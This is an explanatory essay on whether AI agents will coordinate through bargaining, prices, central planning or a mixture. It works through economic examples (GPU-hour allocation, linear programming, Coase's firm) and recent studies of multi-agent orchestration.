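Suppose a negotiation costs a tenth of a cent. If every pair in a group of a thousand agents negotiates once, the total is $499.50, or about 50 cents per agent. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, so the total would be about $500 million, or $500 per agent. Cheaper negotiations would reduce these costs, but the cost per agent would still grow with the number of agents.

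Most pairs of agents have nothing to trade, so the number of pairs exaggerates the problem in one way. But agents must still find out which pairs do, and their deals affect one another. For example, what B should pay C for a GPU-hour depends on what A would later pay B for it.

Deals that need many people's consent are harder still. Suppose a developer would gain $1 million from a building, and each of 100 homeowners would accept $5,000 to allow it. Paying them all would take $500,000, leaving the developer $500,000 better off. But if each holds out for $20,000, the total is $2 million and the developer abandons the project. If all must consent and 99 have agreed to $5,000, the last can demand up to $505,000. Faster agents do not remove this incentive to hold out. Even two parties may fail to agree if each hides what a deal is worth to it, and every additional person with a veto adds another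 chance of failure.

Krier's answer is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that exaggerating would risk killing the deal without raising the exaggerator's payment, but that is true only if no single owner can move the common price. If everyone must consent, the price must be at least as high as the highest figure entered. If 99 owners enter $5,000 and one exaggerates by entering $9,000, the developer can pay all of them $9,000 and still keep $100,000, so exaggerating can raise that owner's payment.

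The club could prevent this by letting a majority vote bind every owner, but then an owner who sincerely objects would lose the right to refuse. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive but would require an authority with the power to tax. Either way, the homeowners would no longer rely on voluntary bargaining alone.

### Do prices come back?

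Defenders of bargaining have a better answer for ordinary trade between two parties, because not everyone has to talk to everyone else. There were 2,346 possible pairs among the 69 agents in Project Deal, but the agents advertised in a shared channel where one message could reach them all. A common dealer also reduces the number of connections, since a thousand agents need only a thousand links to it. Standard contracts settle terms like delivery and refunds in advance, which leaves less to negotiate.

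All three make prices more important. Advertisements usually include an asking price. When Opus listed a lab-grown ruby for $60 in Project Deal, several agents bid it up to $65, much as they would have at an auction. A dealer with a thousand customers and identical goods will probably quote a price instead of negotiating with each customer. And once contracts are standard, a buyer can easily compare offers and refuse to pay $9 for a GPU-hour that another seller offers at $8.

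In the GPU example, C could hold out for a high price because A and B could not buy from anyone else. If many sellers offered identical hours, C could not charge much more than the others. Bargaining among many well-informed agents may therefore produce something close to a clearing price, even if nobody sets out to find one. The agents in the Yale study already relied on prices, since they could look up what similar items had sold for. The clean-air fee in Krier's example is also a price.

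Bargaining keeps its advantage where there is no going rate and few parties are involved. A broken folding bicycle is hard to price because no other is quite like it. The research firm and the shop may want to agree on which pages the agent copies, how fast and at what hours, and a single posted fee cannot cover all of that. With only two parties, or a handful, the number of pairs that have to bargain is hardly a problem.

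However, easy communication also helps central matching. Shahidi and colleagues discuss a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Job seekers and employers rank one another, and a central procedure pairs them so that no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Few labour markets use it, partly because people don't have the patience to rank thousands of jobs. AI agents could write the rankings for them, and a central computer could then make the matches without any bargaining.

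## The case for central planning

A computer that pairs job seekers with employers from their rankings is a planner with one narrow task. Advocates of central planning would have planners allocate machines, materials and computing time too. A planner can compare every use of a resource at once, and it can count needs that people can't pay to meet. In the GPU example, a planner might count each dollar of benefit to the clinic that agent C represents as three. C's values for its first through fifth hours would then be 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3. The planner would assign the five available hours to the uses with the highest values, giving three to C and two to A, whereas the market gave C none.

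### Prices set by a board

In Lange's version of planning, the state owns the factories, but people choose their own jobs and buy consumer goods in ordinary markets. A planning board announces prices for machines and materials. Factory managers must use the cheapest combination of inputs at those prices and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel if factories order more than the mills produce, and lowers it if steel piles up unsold.

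The same procedure works for the five GPU-hours. If the board starts at $4.50, the agents order eight hours in total. At $5.50 they order seven, and at $6.50 they order five, so the board stops. It has found a clearing price in three announcements without seeing anyone's table of values.

The board also decides how much of the state's profits to invest, and citizens receive a share as a "social dividend" on top of their wages. Lange thought such a board could add the cost of pollution to the price of coal. No country, including his native Poland, has adopted his scheme.

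AI removes much of the delay in correcting planned prices. A human planning board might wait months to learn that it had mispriced steel, while an orchestrator could announce a price to a thousand agents, collect their orders and revise the price within seconds. The agents would still have to order what they actually want at the announced price, rather than adjust their orders to influence the next one.

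### Quantities from a linear program

The other kind of plan sets quantities directly. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised the method, linear programming, in 1939 after being asked to plan production for the plywood industry, according to C4SS, an anarchist think tank. A linear program finds the most valuable combination of outputs that the available resources allow. The planner chooses a list of outputs y to maximise v·y, subject to Cy ≤ x, where v lists the value of one unit of each output, x lists the available resources, and C records how much of each resource one unit of each output uses.

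For example, an orchestrator might have 100 GPU-hours and 80 hours of human checking to divide between reports and translations.

| | GPU-hours | Hours of checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 2 | 1 | $40 |
| One translation | 1 | 1 | $30 |
| Available | 100 | 80 | |

The orchestrator chooses r reports and t translations to maximise 40r + 30t, while keeping 2r + t at or below 100 and r + t at or below 80. Producing only reports would use up the GPU-hours after 50 reports, worth $2,000, while producing only translations would use up the checking time after 80 translations, worth $2,400. The best plan is 20 reports and 60 translations, which uses up both resources and is worth $2,600.

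The solution also gives shadow prices. With one more GPU-hour, the best plan would be 21 reports and 59 translations, worth $2,610, so a GPU-hour has a shadow price of $10. With one more hour of checking instead, the best plan would be 19 reports and 62 translations, worth $2,620, so an hour of checking has a shadow price of $20.

These prices let the orchestrator judge a proposed task without solving the whole problem again. A summary that needs one GPU-hour and half an hour of checking would use $20 of resources. If the summary is worth only $15, the orchestrator should reject it.

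But the planner must know from the start that a report is worth $40 and a translation $30. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that Kantorovich only postponed this difficulty (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). Kantorovich had planners produce as much as possible in fixed proportions, such as three translations for every report, but somebody still has to choose those proportions.

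A company can usually judge what goods are worth from what customers pay. A planner for a whole society can do this only if it keeps a market for consumer goods. Citizens could vote on broad aims, but they could hardly vote on how many towels in one town are worth a coat in another. Shalizi points out that the officials who fill in such details are also making value judgments, so the planning office's problem is never purely technical.

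### Working backwards from what people want

Cottrell and Cockshott, the best-known modern advocates of planning, would keep shops, where people would buy consumer goods with tokens earned by working. Planners would expand production of goods that sell for more than the labour that went into them. They would then have to work out how much steel, electricity and other inputs those goods require.

The standard tool for this is an equation from the economist Wassily Leontief:

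x = Ax + d

The list d gives the amounts wanted for final use, x gives the total amounts to produce, and A gives how much of each good it takes to make one unit of each other good. Ax is therefore the amount of each good that industries use up in production.

Consider an economy with two industries, in which a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity and a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel. People want 70 units of electricity and 40 of steel for final use. If e is total electricity and s is total steel, then:

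e = 0.5s + 70

s = 0.2e + 40

Substituting the second equation into the first gives e = 0.1e + 90, so e = 100 and s = 60. Of the 100 units of electricity, 30 go to the steel mills and 70 to final users. Of the 60 units of steel, 20 go to the power stations and 40 to final users.

A computer can reach the same answer by repeated correction. Making 70 units of electricity uses 14 of steel, and making 40 of steel uses 20 of electricity, so the totals rise to 90 of electricity and 54 of steel. The next two rounds give 97 and 58, then 99 and 59.4. The error shrinks about tenfold every two rounds.

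This stays fast in a large economy because making most goods directly uses few others. If each of ten million goods uses 100 others, one round takes a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. So Cottrell and Cockshott had good reason to be confident about computing power for this problem.

Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replies that this is the wrong problem, because the equations assume that planners have already decided how much of everything people should get and that there is only one way to make each good. If mills could also make steel with less electricity and more labour, the equations would not show which method to use. The better method depends on what electricity and labour are worth elsewhere, which a linear program works out. Shalizi adds that some of Cockshott's later papers state this harder problem but do not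 examine how much longer it takes to solve.

### How long the computing takes

Shalizi also estimated how long a linear program for the Soviet economy would take to solve. With the best methods he knew of, the work grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planner must choose. A thousand times as many quantities would take about 30 billion times as much work.

In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a plan must also distinguish a winter coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow, or it will not arrange transport between them. With a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion quantities, and the solving time rises from one second to about a thousand years.

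Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little of this time. Calculating only the prices doesn't help either, because as far as Shalizi knew, that was just as hard as calculating the plan. Splitting the economy into separate problems would help a great deal, but the parts are linked because almost every industry draws on the same supply of labour. If planners ignored these links, each part would behave much like a firm and would need something like a market to coordinate with the rest.

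The thousand-year estimate is now out of date. Ova gives the best theoretical bound as about n^2.37, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 13 million times as much work. Starting from Shalizi's one second, the larger problem would take about five months. Ova estimates that a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would compute a plan with ten billion quantities in about six days. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large, and the method with the best bound is often not the fastest in practice.

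The bound could improve further, because these methods depend on multiplying large tables of numbers. OpenAI lowered the exponent for that operation to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can achieve a lower one, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

Another result from November concerned linear programs themselves. Mathematicians had long known how to solve them in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But size included the number of digits in the data, so a price of $6.4999 could require more steps than one of $6.50. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of quantities and limits. In October, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial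 Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described finding such an algorithm for linear programs as an outstanding open question.

OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which the company released on 24 November. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation. Kalai (2026) also reports the discovery in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. The Hirsch conjecture in both titles is a separate question about the geometry of linear programs.

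The new algorithm changes little for planners, because nobody can forecast next year's demand for steel to more than a few digits, and working software already rounds its numbers to a fixed length. A strongly polynomial algorithm can also be slow, since its work may grow as fast as the tenth power of the number of goods.

AI may help planners more by writing software for their particular problem. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models descriptions of problems such as how much stock to hold and which products to offer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost every case tested, even when it had to write the algorithm before seeing the actual numbers. But the problems were well specified, so the model did not have to find out what customers wanted or what a factory could make.

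### Half a plane is no use

The solution to a linear program may include three-tenths of a data centre, and rounding it can produce a plan much worse than the best one. For example, suppose a planner has ten GPU-hours and three jobs that are worthless unless finished. One job needs six hours and is worth $66, and the other two each need five hours and are worth $50. The linear program does all of the first job and four-fifths of another, for a supposed total of $106. Dropping the unfinished job leaves $66, but skipping the first job and finishing the other two would earn $100.

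Three jobs give eight combinations to check, and 50 jobs give more than a quadrillion. Clever methods can skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case.

AI has made some theoretical progress here too. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem of this kind takes exponentially many steps. The new algorithm still takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow expects that it will never beat existing software in practice.

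But Fortnow also writes that he is running out of real-world problems that existing methods cannot handle, apart from breaking codes. That favours the planner, because a plan only has to be good, not optimal, and the hardest imaginable cases may never come up in practice.

Increasing returns cause similar trouble. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew even if the plane is nearly empty, so half a flight in a plan does not cost half as much as a whole one. Lange's rule for managers also has a problem with software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. If the price equals the cost of one more copy, sales will never pay for the programmers. The board would have to pay them from other revenue and decide which programs were worth writing.

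Markets have trouble with these cases too. No single hourly price could allocate the two GPU-hours that one agent needed together, and industries with high fixed costs tend towards monopoly. Ova, though sceptical of planning, acknowledges that markets do not solve the planner's problem either. They produce a workable approximation, so it is fair to compare them with an approximate plan rather than a perfect one.

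No algorithm can supply missing data. A planner needs to know what resources exist, what each factory can do with them, and how this would change if a port closed or a harvest failed. Planning in advance for every combination of just ten such events would multiply the number of quantities by 1,024. At the growth rate Ova gives, the computation would then take more than 200,000 years instead of six days. A sensible planner would instead make a new plan when an event occurred, and would need new data each time.

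A market that covered every combination would be just as unwieldy. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note on Shalizi's website, points out that the standard proofs of market equilibrium assume a separate market for every good in every possible circumstance, so traders would have to follow an enormous number of prices. The note suggests that an economy may have to choose between requiring one planner to know too much and having more markets than everyone else can follow.

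### An AI that corrects prices

In *Max*, the legal scholar Edward Parson sets aside the computing objection by imagining an AI called Max with unlimited computing power. He then asks how Max should run an economy.

Parson rejects the most obvious answer, which is for Max to tell everyone what to produce. The people carrying out the plan would know things that Max didn't, and would have their own reasons to hide them or to work less hard. Soviet planners had this problem, and more computing power would not solve it. Max might avoid this problem by setting prices instead, as Lange proposed, because managers could respond using what they knew.

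His preferred version leaves markets to set prices and has Max add taxes and subsidies to correct them. Economists call these Pigovian taxes, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for harm they do to others. The dispute between the research firm and the shop shows why this might work better than orders. Copying the catalogue cost the shop $100 by day and $10 by night. If Max charges the firm those amounts, the firm loses $40 by copying during the day and gains $40 at night, so it copies at night. Max needs to know only the harm to the shop to set these charges, whereas to issue the right order it would also need to know what each option was worth to the firm.

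Parson thinks such a system could also limit monopoly power and, under further assumptions, collect taxes without discouraging useful activity. When C sold its GPU-hours at $6.50 each, it gained $1.50 on the hour it valued at $5. If an ordinary tax took $2 an hour, C might keep that hour. Max could tax that sale at $1, so that C would still gain 50 cents by selling, and charge more on the hours that C valued less.

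Max would still need a lot of data, and the shop would have reason to exaggerate its losses. Parson also asks how an economy run this way would keep producing new ideas, and how citizens could control the definition of welfare that Max pursues. He argues for correcting a market centrally, which gives little support for replacing the market with central planning.

### Copies with the same goal

Parson's objection to quantity planning assumes that the people carrying out the plan have interests of their own, which AI agents might not have. If a thousand copies of one model were all trying to maximise the total value of the plan, a copy that exaggerated its need for GPU-hours would lower the total it was trying to raise, so it would need no bonus for honesty. Every copy could also report in the same format, so the orchestrator would not have to reconcile different accounting methods.

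Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to planners, so agents like these would remove one of the most serious obstacles to planning. They would resemble what economists call a team, whose members share a goal but know different things. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* quotes a summary of work by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont on two-person teams. They found that centralisation is better when one member has much better information and poor coordination does a lot of harm. An orchestrator that has read every agent's report and must stop two agents from rewriting the same file fits that description well.

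But copies of a model do not necessarily share an objective, because an agent's aims also depend on its instructions. If one copy is told to produce as many reports as possible and another to produce translations, they will compete for GPU-hours. In the earlier example, giving the first copy everything it could use would produce 50 reports worth $2,000, $600 less than the output of the best plan.

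A company that runs both copies can tell them to maximise the total instead. This removes the reason to compete, though each copy may still overrate its own work because it has little information about the other's. The planner can reduce this problem by giving both copies the shadow prices, so that the first copy can work out how many translations its next report would displace.

When copies of a model work for different principals, the planner cannot simply rewrite their instructions, and sharing a model does not make them act as a team. In the run of Project Deal that counted, every agent used the same Claude model, yet each haggled for its own principal. A seller's agent that told a buyer's agent the seller's lowest acceptable price would have failed the seller.

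Even copies that share an objective may share mistakes. If every copy overestimates the checking time its task needs by a fifth, a thousand reports will not reveal the mistake. The plan will leave checkers idle, and the orchestrator may also miss the error if it runs on the same model. Mixing models would make some of these errors easier to catch, but the agents might then interpret the shared goal differently.

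## The case for a mixture

The company that divided 100 GPU-hours between reports and translations followed a plan, but it could have rented those hours at a market price and sold the finished work to customers. Most businesses plan their internal work this way while buying and selling on markets, and defenders of a mixture expect AI agents to do the same.

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. A workman who changes departments usually does so because someone ordered him to, not because one department outbid the other. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer instead makes one contract, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. This is most useful when the employer can't say in advance what will need doing.

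Coase thought that one giant firm doesn't make everything because management costs rise as a firm takes on more, and managers make more mistakes about where to use resources. Both problems get worse if the work is varied or spread out, or if prices keep changing. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. He wrote that a competitive system has an "optimum" amount of planning. He added that states impose their plans on industry, whereas firms arise voluntarily. If a firm plans badly, it can go back to buying what it had been making.

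### Ten tasks

Suppose a company has ten tasks that its own agents and outside agents could do equally well for the same fee, so only the cost of coordination differs. Buying a task adds $6 to find a seller, agree terms and check the result. Managing the first task in-house adds $1, the second $2, the third $3 and so on, because each new task can clash with all the others under way.

The company should keep six tasks and buy the other four. The sixth task costs $6 to coordinate either way, but the seventh would cost $7 inside and $6 to buy. Coordination costs $45 with this split, compared with $55 for keeping all ten tasks and $60 for buying them all.

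| | Cost of buying a task | Cost of managing the 1st, 2nd, 3rd... task | Tasks kept inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6 | $1, $2, $3... | 6 | $45 |
| Trading gets cheaper | $3 | $1, $2, $3... | 3 | $27 |
| Managing gets cheaper | $6 | $0.50, $1, $1.50... | 10 | $27.50 |
| Both get cheaper | $3 | $0.50, $1, $1.50... | 6 | $22.50 |

If AI halves the cost of buying, the company keeps only three tasks. If AI halves the cost of managing instead, even the tenth task costs just $5 to manage in-house, so the company keeps them all. If both costs halve, the company keeps the same tasks as before.

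Coase listed the telephone among the inventions that make firms larger, because it helps managers direct distant work. In a footnote he added that it would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work within the firm.

### Smaller firms or giant ones

Shahidi and colleagues expect falling transaction costs to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that firms may shrink as a result, though not evenly. A company that has built its records around one supplier's software can't easily leave, so the supplier could raise its price. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that such specialised investments give firms a reason to bring work in-house.

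Hadfield and Koh give reasons to think that firms made up of AI agents could grow larger than human firms. They suggest that human nature limits the size of human firms, since people can pass on only part of what they know and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk.

A firm staffed by copies could also share one agent's improvement, such as a better way to process invoices, with every other copy, whereas a human firm would have to retrain its staff. More work would also produce more training data, so the largest firm's costs might keep falling. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. They caution that large firms may not have market power, and may not harm consumers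 even if they do.

In that economy, central planning would have spread without any government ordering it. But the argument assumes that developers can reliably give agents the goals they intend, and Hadfield and Koh stress that they can't. Copies that share mistakes could also worsen Coase's problem of managerial error. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning about correlated errors. Automated trading probably worsened that crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

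### Orchestrators inside, offers outside

Current practice roughly follows Coase's pattern. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) report in *MarketBench* that commercial coding agents rely on central software that divides the work, assigns the parts and decides what to do when one fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that sends a research topic to another agent and receives the findings through A2A, a standard for messages between agents. Agents with different owners have no common orchestrator, so they make offers and pay each other, as they did in Project Deal.

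In some systems, agents bid for tasks that a manager assigns. In the "contract net", a method that predates language models, the manager announces a task and agents reply with their confidence, expected cost and expected time. The manager picks one agent, which does the work and reports back. The method doesn't require payments, so a company can use it among its own agents.

Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to show when bids are worth collecting. Suppose a finished job is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a strong agent costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the first. The average profit is $4 a job whether you always use the cheap agent, always use the strong one, or run both every time.

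Now suppose each agent knows beforehand whether it will succeed, and bids only if it will. The cheap agent takes half the jobs and earns $9 on each. The strong agent takes another 40% and earns $6 on each, and nobody wastes money on the remaining 10%. The average across all jobs rises to $6.90.

That gain depends on models accurately predicting their own performance, which the tested models mostly failed to do. On 93 software tasks, six models each succeeded between 75% and 81% of the time, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would use about 1,800 tokens, the units of text that models process, and used about 56,000. Showing the models their past results improved their predictions but hardly changed what they earned in simulated auctions. An owner with good records may therefore lose little by assigning the work directly, at least until models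 predict their own performance better.

### It depends on the task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams run by an orchestrator with teams of equals that debated until they agreed. It used models from three companies and gave teams and single agents matching computing budgets. The table shows how much better or worse each team did than a single agent.

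| Task | Orchestrator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. But a single agent can craft a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. When an orchestrator gave these steps to separate agents, they spent much of their budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, so teams may help less as models improve.

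Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the limit on how much faster a team can be than one agent. If s agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest must happen in sequence, the team can be at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Five agents can be up to 3.6 times as fast if they can share 90% of the work, but only 1.2 times as fast if they can share 20%.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared assigned and self-chosen tasks in teams of up to five coding agents. The median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and 0.88 times as fast when the agents chose their own. The self-organised teams also had a median of 19 test failures, against 4 for the teams with assigned tasks, partly because agents overwrote one another's files. But self-organised teams coped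 better with slow teammates, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. The comparison favours planning, since the researchers already knew how the tasks fitted together and no planner had to work it out.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) found that agents produced better answers when they chose their own roles than when a coordinator assigned them. Sixteen agents took turns in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it. Their answers scored 0.875 out of 1, against 0.767 with a coordinator. In a smaller trial, agents that all chose at once did worst and often duplicated one another's roles. A language model did the scoring, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

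These two results are compatible. Mieczkowski's self-organised agents worked simultaneously and interfered with one another, whereas Dochkina's took turns. A fixed order may matter more than fixed roles, though taking turns is slower than working in parallel.

The agents in both studies, and in Kim's, worked towards a common goal and did not trade. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a market, with a simulated factory in which work cells could bid for jobs. In one set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a central planner finished 9.8 of ten jobs on average in 78 units of simulated time, using 118 messages. Bidding finished all ten in 64 units and used less energy, but took 471 messages. It also broke shared limits more often, though it exceeded the energy budget by a smaller total amount. A factory owner might still prefer the planner if messages were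 expensive or if every breach brought a fine.

### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought a choice between markets and the state left out much of how people cooperate. She studied communities that manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation by their own rules. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for their starting places, then moved along one place each day so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They didn't need to price the spots or have an official assign them.

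Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many centres of decision that overlap and are partly independent. For an agent that floods websites with requests, one centre might be the shop that limits its own traffic, another the hosting company that protects its servers, and a third a group of shops that share a list of offenders. A court could settle disputes that they can't. Each centre can use local knowledge, and a bad rule in one place need not spread everywhere. But the centres' rules may conflict. The fishers Ostrom studied also knew one another and expected to fish the same waters for years, whereas a newly created agent may have no reputation to lose.

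One arrangement in the factory experiment partly resembled this structure. Cells could refuse work, and each area of the factory tried to solve its own problems before passing them up to the plant. This arrangement finished nine of the ten jobs with Gemini 3 Flash but only 2.8 with GPT-5.4, because most of the GPT-5.4 runs stalled. This is weak evidence about independent centres, since all the levels belonged to one factory, but it does show that local freedom can leave no one to keep the whole job moving.

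### When a mixture predicts something

Almost every economy is a mixture, so a mixture is a safe prediction. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey, calls combining hierarchy with decentralisation "a practical solution" that balances the strengths of both. But test results vary. Dochkina's mixed method came first, while the factory's mixed method finished the fewest jobs. Kim and colleagues added direct contact between agents to a team with an orchestrator, which raised the computing overhead from 285% to 515%. On financial analysis, the combined team did slightly worse than teams that used only one of the two.

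Coase's theory can also be made to fit any outcome. If a firm pays an outsider to do a task, an economist can always conclude that managing the task internally would have cost more. The theory makes predictions only if economists can estimate these costs beforehand, so defenders of a mixture point to conditions that anyone can check.

Common ownership favours planning. An owner can move GPU-hours from one agent to another without paying compensation, because the same owner bears both the loss and the gain. With separate owners, the transfer requires consent. Gemp and colleagues object that systems with a global planner assume full information and ignore each agent's private costs of doing the work.

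Stable tasks also favour planning. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) points out that fixing assignments in advance requires seeing the whole job. Yet Coase thought firms would hardly exist without uncertainty. The two claims concern different kinds of uncertainty. A company that doesn't know what it will need tomorrow has reason to keep agents on hand and direct them as needs arise, while one that knows the task but not who can do it best has reason to ask for bids.

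The number of parties matters mainly when ownership is divided. Two firms can bargain over an unusual job, but a thousand buyers of identical GPU-hours will do better with a posted price.

Work that is easy to measure is easier to buy. A company can agree to pay for a software repair only if it passes certain tests, but it can't so easily test whether legal advice is sound. *COALESCE* (2025), which studies agents that outsource tasks to one another, notes that the uncertain quality of a language model's skills makes offers harder to compare. A buyer may also have to answer for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that the organisation that does a task may not be the one that must defend it, so a company might buy legal advice from an outside agent but check it itself.

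Together, these conditions lead to the testable prediction that a company will plan routine work among its own agents, buy standard computing time at posted prices, and negotiate one-off jobs with outsiders. They are much less useful for predicting cases where they conflict, such as legal advice that is hard to measure but that only another company's agent can give.

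## Does the needed knowledge exist before anyone trades?

A client often learns what legal advice was worth only after following it. The GPU example avoided this problem by giving every agent a complete list of values at the start. In a real economy somebody has to find those values, and the two sides of the calculation debate disagree about whether they exist before anyone trades.

Supporters of planning have often assumed that the needed knowledge exists before anyone trades. On this view, shoppers already know what they want and factory managers know what they can make, so a planner needs only enough sensors and computers to collect the facts. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed that the Soviet authorities build a nationwide computer network to do this, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. The authorities balked at the cost, over $1 trillion in today's money.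 Chile's socialist government tried something similar by telex in 1971, but the coup of 1973 cut it short. Neither project got far enough to test the assumption.

Critics of planning reply that people can't put much of what they know into words. They also argue that some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. AI weakens the first objection far more than the second.

### Skill without words

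Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which textbooks can hold, from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a farmer may know that one corner of a field drains badly. A planner could learn that by asking the farmer or burying a moisture sensor there.

In a harder case from Cosmos Institute, a bank manager senses that something is wrong while talking to a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she couldn't list these cues. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

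A machine may still be able to learn such knowledge. Polanyi thought that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, and he may have been right, but self-driving cars learned that skill from examples. Cosmos Institute accepts this and argues that the bank manager is different, because she interprets people's intentions and has her own reputation at stake. But a planner only needs to predict who will repay. If a model did that better than bank managers, it would hardly matter that the model had no reputation to lose.

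Cosmos Institute's point about records is harder to answer. No model can learn from what nobody recorded, and people choose what to record, such as the accounts and the meeting transcript but not the handshake. A bank could record more, but it would have to guess in advance what might matter.

Markets miss some of this knowledge too. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a software developer who knows that a program keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off. Other people in the company know how much privacy matters to users, but they don't know about the 72 hours. Gogoll argues that nothing like a price brings the two facts together. So the existence of tacit knowledge isn't by itself an argument for markets.

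### The Walkman

The other objection is Hayek's bolder claim, developed in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that competition creates knowledge as well as passing it on. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he went ahead despite the rest of the company's objections. On this account, no survey could have found the demand, because people came to want a Walkman partly from seeing one.

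The example supports markets less than it first appears to. Morita got his way by giving orders inside a firm, and a state-owned Sony could have put the same player in shops and counted the sales. Discovery needed someone free to try an unpopular idea and customers free not to buy it. A market does give such ideas more chances. If Morita had lost the argument, a rival could have tried the idea with its own money, whereas a single planning board's refusal would have been final.

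The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela restate Mises's argument about machines and materials in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), which Kiesling quotes in *AI and Economic Calculation*. Engineers can usually think of many ways to make a product, but Boettke and Candela argue that only profits and losses show which ways are worth using. Human Progress' *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets* likewise argues that prices come from competitive bidding, so a computer can't collect them the way it can collect facts about the physical world.

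A linear program can't add a good or a method that nobody has thought of. The discovery argument is therefore strongest where products and methods are changing, and weak for something like next month's supply of bread.

### Moving know-how to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the best reply to the critics in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns what people on the spot know into data that a central office can copy, pool and use.

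Their model concerns who should own a business's assets, such as the ovens in a chain of cafés. A manager who studies the neighbourhood's tastes makes the café more valuable. If the manager owns the ovens, that effort pays off even after a quarrel with headquarters, so the manager has more reason to make it. As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, the model favours local ownership, as Hayek would have expected. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the ovens, it can also coordinate the cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

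λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. When headquarters directs the cafés together, a manager's extra effort yields λ times as much. A manager could realise a fraction α of the value of that effort without headquarters.

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only five, central ownership is sure to be better only when coordination makes effort about 2.5 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, 1.25 times is enough. Below these thresholds, either arrangement might be better.

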